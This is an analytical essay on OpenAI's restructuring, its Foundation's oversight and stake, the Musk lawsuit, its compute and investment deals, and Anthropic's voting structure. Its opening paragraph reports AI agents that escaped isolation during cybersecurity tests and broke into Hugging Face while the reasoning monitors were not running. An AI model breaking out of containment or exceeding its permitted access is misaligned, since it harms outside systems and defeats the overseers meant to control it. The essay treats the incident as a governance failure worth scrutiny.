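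A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain questions whether OpenAI considered only its mission in making these decisions.

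It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, so blaming its members for ignoring them would be unfair. But the incident shows that their best-known power, halting a release, cannot prevent harm from a model the company is still testing. The committee may also oversee how OpenAI develops models, but part-time directors can do that properly only if they have staff who tell them what is happening.

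Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help with this oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." The Foundation can demand staff and other resources from the corporation free of charge, so it could ask for more help if the committee needs it. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. But borrowed employees would have to check the work of the company that pays them, so it would be better if the Foundation hired some of its own.

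### Seven directors on both boards

When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance."

That is a reasonable aim after 2023, when a divided board nearly destroyed the company. But it makes the Foundation's power to remove directors look rather weak, because seven of the eight people who would vote on a removal could be voting on their own. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also described the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman.

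The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, though the corporation's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent, but its board decides who counts as independent. By late October 2026, the Foundation also had to have a second director who does not sit on the corporation's board.

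Weeks before that deadline, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named such a director. OpenAI had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Even with a second separate director, the Foundation would have only two directors with no duties to the corporation, and they could raise concerns but could not outvote the others.

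Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever made the company follow its values. That goes too far, because the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, though it then had to take him back, and Kolter's committee has delayed models. Weissman's criticism is stronger when applied to the future, because the current directors mostly joined after that crisis and are much less independent of the company than Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were.

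### The Foundation's stake

At closing, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI, all of them now own the same ordinary stock and gain in proportion to their stakes when its value rises.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of more than about 16.6% a year. The number of extra shares rises with the price. OpenAI describes the possible payout as "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed its size.

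Later fundraising reduced existing shareholders' percentages. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. If OpenAI issued all the shares at once, the new investors got 14.3% of the company and the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, worth $190 billion. The Foundation's actual percentage may be a little higher, because $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depended on future conditions. Not For Private Gain's September estimate of close to $200 billion is consistent with this. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by the same month.

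The Foundation became richer on paper despite owning a smaller share. It kept its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares. But other shareholders could now remove a director against its wishes slightly more easily. With 22.3% of the votes, the Foundation would need allies with about 11% to block a removal, up from just over 7%.

The Foundation has so far spent very little of this wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Slow spending in the first few months is understandable, since the Foundation cannot easily spend shares in an unlisted company, but even $1 billion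 is less than 1% of what it owns.

### What the Foundation gave up

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company but had a right to all profits above the caps. That right would have paid nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, in which case the nonprofit would have received most of the money. OpenAI had promoted the caps as a way to make sure that exceptional profits from AGI would benefit humanity.

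Whether the restructuring benefits the nonprofit financially depends heavily on the chance of huge profits. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old structure gave the nonprofit 2% until everyone else had received $1 trillion, and everything after that. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $10 billion under the old structure and $130 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, those amounts would be $9 trillion and $2.6 trillion. In this example, the new deal is better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

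If $500 billion and $10 trillion were the only possible outcomes, the old claim would be worth more on average if the larger one had more than about a 2% chance. The warrant raises that threshold, since it would pay out if the share price rose enough. The real caps may also have added up to far more than $1 trillion. OpenAI has not published the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

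Even so, there is a good argument for the new stake. The nonprofit's old claim was to all profits above a very high level, so it would be worth little if OpenAI fell behind before reaching that level. To get there, OpenAI needed to raise money that investors were increasingly unwilling to provide under the old terms. The Foundation can also sell ordinary shares and begin spending much sooner, a benefit that Not For Private Gain acknowledges.

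### The dispute over a fair price

In response to critics, OpenAI says the Foundation's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It also says the stake and warrant position the Foundation to become the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. But the unanimous vote is not very reassuring, because seven of the eight directors were going to govern the company on the other side of the transaction.

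The attorneys general provide better support. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal and made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of her three main concerns. Bonta was more cautious in his agreement. He relied on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, so he did not formally certify that the price was fair, and he reserved his rights.

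Public Citizen had asked both attorneys general to reject an earlier version of the restructuring that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally controlled it. A larger stake would not have answered that objection, because the group was mainly concerned with who really ran OpenAI.

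Not For Private Gain judged the final deal a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It would be satisfied with the price only if the stake and warrant matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old claim, which it calls unlikely. The group also worries that the warrant rewards speed, which could make the Safety and Security Committee less willing to delay a model. This concern seems overstated, because OpenAI says the warrant depends on the share price at the end of 15 years. A delay of a few months would therefore cost the Foundation little unless OpenAI permanently lost its position. The 26% stake gives the Foundation a more immediate reason to oppose a delay, because its value can fall by billions of dollars on the day a product slips.

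On the available evidence, the Foundation got far more money than OpenAI reportedly first intended to give it, and it may well have gained overall if OpenAI grows only as fast as a very successful technology company. It did worst in the case its founders cared about most, where AGI makes a few owners extraordinarily rich. It also lost its claim to govern AGI in that case, because Microsoft's licence no longer excluded AGI.

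### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. He accused Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. In an April 2026 filing covered by Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026), he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation. Reported figures for the amount he sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion.

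Musk's claim against Microsoft could have made investors more cautious about pressing a nonprofit to restructure. An investor that does so normally risks only its money. If Musk had proved that OpenAI broke a charitable trust and that Microsoft knowingly and substantially helped, Microsoft could have been liable for its part.

OpenAI replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions. Its lawyers said that he had proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it, and that he was now trying to sabotage a competitor of xAI, his own AI company. They also argued that he had waited too long to sue, and this argument decided the case.

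On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed all his claims too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who immediately adopted its verdict. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for harm were August 2021 and August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, which he added that November, the cut-off was November 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that the jury found any harm to Musk came before these dates. Musk had testified that he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023.

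The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains that questions about the time limits for suing came first on the verdict form, and the jury's answers to them ended the case. OpenAI's lawyers could fairly call this a complete victory in court, but it did not establish that the restructuring was lawful or that the Foundation received a fair price.

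Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That court does not appear to have ruled on the case. A separate appeal there by xAI concerns alleged theft of trade secrets. Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before a court could consider what OpenAI and Microsoft had done.

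## OpenAI's deals with Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025. Between September 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI agreed to large deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Having more suppliers made it easier for OpenAI to resist pressure from any one of them. But OpenAI also promised to spend far more than it earned, which made it dependent on whoever would fund the difference.

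| Partner | What OpenAI gets | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion; computing; sales through Amazon's cloud | Stake of roughly 5%; $138 billion of cloud orders; exclusive rights to sell one product |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, after a plan for up to $100 billion | Shares in OpenAI |
| AMD | Chips; up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each | Firm order for one gigawatt of chips, perhaps five more |
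| Oracle | Data-centre capacity | Reportedly $300 billion over about five years |

### What Amazon paid for

Amazon supplied OpenAI's computing when the lab started in 2015, before Microsoft took over, according to GeekWire. Amazon returned as a supplier on 3 November 2025, less than a week after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI promised to spend at least $38 billion over seven years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025). The contract gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, so it reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft but not on Nvidia.

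On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a much larger deal. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract. OpenAI also promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. In return, Amazon got customised OpenAI models for its products and became the only outside cloud company that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform.

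Amazon had to buy the first $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the company had to buy the other $35 billion once OpenAI either met certain milestones, which Amazon did not publish, or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could buy them earlier, and the commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

The contract for the second part, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), made the $35 billion depend on the commercial relationship. Amazon's duty to pay would end if the agreement to offer OpenAI's models on AWS ended. Amazon also did not have to pay while OpenAI had a deal to sell itself. Amazon blacked out further conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements". Until the money was paid, OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid any dispute with Amazon.

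The price also favoured Amazon. The share numbers in the contract work out at about $687.69 a share for both parts, so Amazon could still buy at that price if OpenAI became more valuable. If OpenAI became less valuable, Amazon could wait and hope that neither trigger occurred before 2029.

Amazon paid quickly, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $21.3 billion after June, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). Amazon did not disclose which milestones, if any, triggered the payments. The $13.7 billion payment looks voluntary, because a milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. But this is uncertain, because the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented a full one.

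Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reported in August that the Financial Times put Amazon's stake at roughly 5%. By November, new investors were paying a share price that valued Amazon's $50 billion investment at more than $70 billion. The stake gives Amazon little formal power because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. Amazon also lost some leverage when it finished paying, because it can no longer threaten to withhold the $35 billion. Its remaining leverage comes from OpenAI's need for Amazon's chips and customers.

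### The conflict with Microsoft

When OpenAI signed with Amazon, Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Amazon tried to design a product that fell outside those rights. They called it a "stateful runtime environment" and planned to offer it on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models.

*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that each request to a stateless API is independent, so the developer has to send all the context every time. A stateful service keeps the context. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle a claim that takes two weeks. With a stateless API, the insurer's software would have to resend the relevant file with every question, while an agent on a stateful service could keep the file and continue from its last step.

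Altman told CNBC (2026) on the day of the announcement that Microsoft still had "stateless API exclusivity", which implied that the Amazon product was allowed. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) warned, however, that the companies would have to be careful around the Microsoft contract. GeekWire reported that OpenAI and Amazon had announced that Trainium chips would support Frontier, while Microsoft said Frontier would stay on Azure. Both statements can be true only if Frontier runs partly on each company's cloud.

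Microsoft has not published its legal argument for the lawsuit it reportedly considered. It would probably have argued that a stateful service is still an API, even with memory added, because it still has to send requests to a model. OpenAI could have replied that customers were buying a different product. Without the full contract, it is impossible to know who would have won.

Amazon's offer improved OpenAI's bargaining position whatever the answer. OpenAI could already complain that exclusivity was driving away customers, but it had no firm figure. Now the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid depended on a collaboration that Microsoft might stop. This made a defeat in court more dangerous for OpenAI, but Microsoft would have shared the loss through its stake in OpenAI and its revenue share. Two months later, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in the April 2026 amendment, probably more because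 of Amazon's money than because of the distinction between stateless and stateful services.

OpenAI still grants exclusive rights, however. When CNBC asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, how long his company's rights would last, he said only that the partnership would last a long time. Amazon's rights are much narrower than Microsoft's once were, but another cloud company that wants to sell Frontier will face the same kind of obstacle.

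Amazon also gained a second partner. Jassy said the two largest AI labs, evidently meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, were now both betting on Trainium. If either asks for better terms, Amazon can point to demand from the other.

### Nvidia's letter and Oracle's contract

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Letters of intent usually aren't binding, and this one never became a binding investment contract. Nvidia instead committed $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

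The smaller investment may have left OpenAI more independent. Under the original plan, Nvidia would have invested an average of $10 billion for each gigawatt of its chips that OpenAI installed. A rival's chips would have had to be $10 billion cheaper per gigawatt to make up for the lost investment, although OpenAI would have given Nvidia shares in return. Unless the $30 billion came with similar undisclosed conditions, OpenAI can now choose other chips without losing Nvidia's money.

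The Oracle deal is simpler because neither company takes shares in the other. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Oracle has to build much of this capacity before OpenAI pays for it. If OpenAI asked for more time, Oracle might have to agree, since few other customers could take over such a large order. But Oracle would be a tougher creditor than Microsoft or Amazon. They would get back some of the value of any concession through their shares in OpenAI, whereas Oracle would simply be paid less or later.

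### How AMD pays OpenAI to buy its chips

AMD is Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. On 5 October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the warrant as an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases" of its products. When the deal was announced, the shares were worth about $33 billion, according to GamesBeat, or roughly $206 each.

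OpenAI earns the shares in steps, a process called vesting. The first batch vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last only after OpenAI has bought six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach targets that rise to $600 for the last batch. OpenAI must meet other technical and commercial conditions before it can use the vested shares. It loses any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030.

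AMD kept the detailed schedule and the price of the chips confidential, so this example assumes that each gigawatt of chips costs $20 billion and that the shares vest in six equal batches of 26.7 million, one for each gigawatt. The table shows what the chips' net cost to OpenAI would be in three cases, after it sells its shares. In the second case, AMD's share price never gets high enough for the last two batches to vest.

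| Chips bought | Share price at sale | Price of chips | Value of shares | Net cost | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $250 | $20 billion | $6.7 billion | $13.3 billion | 33% |
| 6 gigawatts, four batches vest | $400 | $120 billion | $42.7 billion | $77.3 billion | 36% |
| 6 gigawatts, all vest | $600 | $120 billion | $96 billion | $24 billion | 80% |

The warrant therefore works like a discount that grows with AMD's share price, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller percentage of the company. They may not mind, since OpenAI gets the biggest discount only if the share price has nearly tripled from $206.

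In the example, however, OpenAI must find $20 billion for the first gigawatt before it receives any of the shares that provide the discount. It can then sell those shares to help pay for the second, so the warrant helps only a buyer that can already afford the first.

OpenAI has promised to buy only the first gigawatt, so it can walk away from the other five. This gives it much more freedom than a take-or-pay contract, but walking away becomes expensive near the end. Suppose OpenAI has bought five gigawatts and AMD's shares have reached $600. The last batch of shares would be worth $16 billion, reducing the net cost of the sixth gigawatt to $4 billion. Nvidia would have to cut its prices drastically to win that order.

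AMD gets no shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot vote AMD shares until it exercises the warrant. In February 2026 AMD gave Meta, which also develops AI models, a warrant for the same number of shares and the same final share-price target of $600. Large buyers may come to expect such terms, which would reduce any cost advantage OpenAI has over its competitors.

### How much OpenAI has promised to spend

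By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* (2025). That was more than 100 times its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. OpenAI legally owed less than this total, because at least some of its plans with chip companies were optional. Its announced or reported orders with Microsoft ($250 billion), Oracle ($300 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) add up to $688 billion, which is still nearly 20 times the $35 billion in revenue it forecast for 2026.

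OpenAI expects its revenue to grow enough to meet these commitments, and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. In autumn 2025 it told them it might not make a profit until 2029 and could use up $115 billion by then, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025). The $122 billion it raised by March 2026 should have covered that. Altman told CNBC in February that the money would give OpenAI "a very long runway", though he expected to need more eventually. By September OpenAI was trying to raise another $30 billion.

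OpenAI's costs had evidently grown faster than it expected. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), based on a Financial Times report, gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. Part of that was pay in shares, which uses no cash, so OpenAI's bank balance fell by less. Still, a company losing money at this rate will soon need new investors or lenders.

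Adding suppliers made OpenAI less dependent on each one. If Microsoft demands too much for new capacity, OpenAI can ask Amazon or Oracle. But it has to pay all of them from the same revenue. If it earns $85 billion in 2027 instead of $105 billion, it will have to raise another $20 billion, cut other spending or ask suppliers for more time. A supplier that agrees to wait will want to know that the others are waiting too. OpenAI could then have to negotiate with all of them at once and be much less able to play one off against another.

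### Investors who have not yet invested

OpenAI's autumn 2026 funding round shows how much influence investors can have before they invest. In September OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then cut the target to $20 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price. It also asked banks to find wealthy individuals to supply more. The round was still open on 1 December, and OpenAI had given investors more time to join.

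Investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in its November listing. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Report's *OpenAI не смогла привлечь целевые $30 млрд в преддверии IPO* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reported that some investors disliked OpenAI's losses, its unclear annualised figures and the way it presented a lower valuation as a benefit to them. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

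The lower valuation cost existing shareholders little. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to sell 1.6% of itself at $1.25 trillion, compared with about 1.43% at $1.4 trillion. The difference is worth about $2 billion, or less than two weeks of revenue growth if OpenAI meets its 2027 forecast. The missing $10 billion matters more, because OpenAI has to find it elsewhere or spend less.

Before they pay, investors can wait, offer less or attach conditions, but afterwards they normally cannot ask for the money back. In 2025, SoftBank made part of its investment depend on OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's managers know investors can do this and may change their plans before anyone asks. Suppose that a week before investors are due to send $10 billion, the directors want to delay a profitable model by three months for safety tests. The investors have no right to object, but the directors know that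 some may withhold their money until the model is released. The complaints reported in 2026 were about price and finances rather than safety, so there is no sign that investors in this round used their leverage to discourage such a delay.

A stock-market listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors, but OpenAI has delayed it. The company filed draft papers in June 2026 and planned to list that year. Later that month, Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027.

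Private investors have since valued OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, which may support the decision to wait, but waiting also means relying for longer on a fairly small group of funds that can afford to invest billions. OpenAI also plans to borrow, and its lack of a credit rating could make loans more expensive, according to Exame. Lenders can ask for limits on what a company spends, so borrowing would not necessarily leave OpenAI freer than selling shares would.

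### Is the financing circular?

Critics say that OpenAI's suppliers are paying for their own sales. Fortune (2025) set out the argument in December 2025, when Amazon was reportedly considering a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon would give OpenAI the money, and OpenAI would spend it on AWS computing. Amazon could then report $10 billion in new sales, and OpenAI would get the computing without spending its own cash. "It certainly looks like circular financing," said Charles Fitzgerald, who thought the investment was meant to cover a gap between what OpenAI had promised and what it could afford.

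This would mislead investors if they took Amazon's extra sales as proof that people wanted AI. It would also concentrate Amazon's risk, because if OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both the value of its OpenAI shares and one of its largest customers.

Altman conceded on CNBC in February that the deals would be circular if nobody outside the industry paid for AI services, but said revenue was growing extremely quickly. Suppliers were helping to finance data centres that had to be built before the revenue arrived. Jassy argued that the investment and the chip order were separate decisions. He said that OpenAI chose Trainium because it offered 30% to 40% better performance for the price, and that Amazon invested because it expected a good return.

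Altman has the better answer. Amazon's $50 billion covers 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised AWS, so at least $88 billion must come from customers, lenders or other investors. OpenAI also earns substantial revenue from people who have no stake in it. But its operating loss is about twice its second-quarter revenue, so it still needs investors' money to pay many of its bills. Whether the deals turn out to be circular depends on how quickly revenue from customers replaces that money.

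Jassy's claim that the two decisions were separate is hard to reconcile with the contract, which would have released Amazon from paying the $35 billion if the collaboration had ended. Trainium may well be good value, but OpenAI stood to lose $35 billion by leaving Amazon, so it was not choosing its chips on price and performance alone.

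## Who can vote at Anthropic

Amazon, which has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, owns 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.7%. Neither company can vote its Anthropic shares on ordinary matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about an eighth of the stock but control just over half of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, though it has no claim on the company's value.

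### The five classes of share

Anthropic has had five classes of shares since its November 2026 listing, and only Class A and Class N carry a claim on the company's value. The table is based on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the registration statement Anthropic filed before the listing.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share on general matters |
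| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic partners | Yes | Only where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few special matters |

General matters include the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose and most proposals that go to all shareholders. Founder LLC has a single Class F share, whose weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's roughly 240 million Class A shares made up 3.2% of the class after the listing, so there were about 7.5 billion Class A shares. The Class F share therefore carried slightly more than 7.5 billion votes, and it would gain about a billion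 more if Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC uses this power. Four of them can normally decide, though some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Without a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A voters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of at least three other founders, so he has much less personal control over Anthropic than Elon Musk has over xAI.

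In its filing, Anthropic called the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge gives them less personal reason to chase a high share price, but it doesn't reduce their voting power, which doesn't depend on how many shares they own.

The commentator thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Class E's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. These votes do not count in ordinary elections but could matter a great deal in a dispute over the Trust.

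### What the partners own

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first announced. The company's press release, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), confirms the price and the size of the offering, 980 million shares. About 956 million were new, and the founders sold the rest. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* values the company at that price at about $1.10 trillion on the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, and about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count of 18.14 billion, which adds options and other shares the company has promised.

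Alongside the public offering, seven companies agreed to buy 313 million Class N shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale open only to selected investors. Google and Nvidia each committed about $10 billion of the $26 billion total, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC committed the rest. All seven make chips or chip components or rent out computing power, and several sell to Anthropic. The $107.3 billion figure in some headlines combines the placement with the $81.3 billion public offering.

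The placement gave the seven companies about 2.4% of Anthropic's stock and no ordinary votes. It also gave them little leverage over the listing, because the public offering did not depend on the placement. If all seven had withdrawn, Anthropic would still have raised about $79 billion from its new Class A shares.

Amazon's stake was 14.6% after both sales, according to Bercea's account of the final prospectus. Other reports put it at 14.7%, probably because Anthropic decided to sell 980 million shares instead of the 825 million it had planned a week earlier. Amazon's stake works out at about 1.93 billion shares, and the extra 155 million would have diluted it by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

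Amazon also has convertible notes. Converting them all into shares would reportedly raise its stake to 23.8%, which implies about 1.6 billion more shares. If these were Class N, like the rest of its holding, they would give Amazon a larger claim on Anthropic's value but no more voting power.

Amazon's ownership is reportedly capped at 12%, but it holds 14.6% of the shares outstanding. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages use different share counts. Amazon's 1.93 billion shares are only about 10.6% of the fully diluted count. If the cap applies to that count, Amazon is within it and has room for fewer than 300 million more shares. It could then convert only a small part of its notes and would remain a lender on the rest. The cap might also count only voting shares, in which case Amazon's Class N shares would not count toward it.

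Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic, according to court documents from before the listing. If that cap still applies and is measured against outstanding shares, Google could buy about $17 billion more stock at the listing price. If Google bought new shares at $83 each with the full $30 billion that depends on milestones, its stake would reach about 16%, so Anthropic would have to raise the cap or take less money.

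Amazon also had $15 billion left to invest in Anthropic at the end of July 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, under an arrangement that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, the arrangement runs until May 2029. The leverage this gives Amazon depends on how much Anthropic needs the money. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The company then raised much more in the listing, so it could probably do without Amazon's $15 billion for some time.

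Amazon and Google can vote in some cases. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class vote separately on a charter change that would harm that class in particular, even if their shares otherwise carry no vote. The two companies appear to own roughly two-thirds of Class N, so together they could probably block such a change. This power protects the terms of their investment but does not let them decide which models Anthropic releases.

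### When a partner sells

Class N shares generally become voting shares only when an unaffiliated buyer gets them. A partner therefore can't gain votes by moving its shares to a company it controls, but it can give votes to an unaffiliated buyer by selling them.

If Amazon sold all 1.93 billion of its shares to outside investors, the number of Class A shares would rise from about 7.5 billion to 9.4 billion, and the buyers would have about 20% of them. Founder LLC, the founders' company, would still have 50.1% of the general vote, so the buyers would have only about 10%. Existing Class A holders would lose those 10 percentage points.

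The sale would matter more once the Class F share was gone, because the buyers would then have a fifth of the votes for the directors the Trust does not elect. If Google had also sold its shares, the buyers of both companies' shares would together have a third. Anthropic could not choose the buyers, and some might be funds that want faster growth.

Amazon could also put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to sell its shares quickly. Its holding is nearly twice as large as the whole public offering, so a quick sale would lower the share price. Anthropic would then have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money or to pay its staff. But carrying out the threat would also be expensive for Amazon, which would get less for each share it sold.

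For now, a threat to sell shares would also take time to carry out. Nearly all existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders and certain large holders agreed to wait up to 365 days, though Anthropic releases some shares in stages before then. Shares from the private placement have no such lock-up, but US securities law restricts their resale.

### Two votes, step by step

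Suppose Anthropic delays a profitable model for safety tests, and an investor proposes a motion asking the board to release it. All Class A shareholders, including the founders, vote for the motion, giving it 49.9% of the total vote. But four of the seven founders direct that the company's Class F share be voted against it, and the motion fails with 50.1% opposed. This is possible because the founders can vote their own shares differently from the company's.

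The founders would probably oppose the motion with their own shares too. Each founder's shares carry about 1.6% of the general vote, or 11.2% for all the founders together. The outside investors would then have 38.7%, and the founders 61.3%. Amazon and Google would have no votes. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned Class A buyers in its prospectus that they could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

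Outside investors can decide the result only if the founders disagree. If three founders favoured the motion, three opposed it and one abstained, the Class F share would generally follow the other shareholders. With 60% of Class A votes in favour, the motion would get 60% of the total and pass.

Suppose that investors and the founders want to remove a director whom the Trust elected. Only the trustees can remove her, by voting the Trust's single Class T share. Amazon could offer Anthropic better terms on computing if she left, but the trustees have no financial stake in the company and would not personally benefit from accepting.

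The Trust's power is also indirect. It can't dismiss Amodei or order the company to delay a model. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elect until a majority of the board agreed. Because they elect four of the seven directors, they could in principle do this even if every shareholder objected.

### How the Trust reached a majority

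Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to choose directors who would have no financial reason to put profits ahead of the company's mission. The trustees must be financially disinterested, and Anthropic looks for people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, so neither investors nor founders can appoint a trustee directly. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust.

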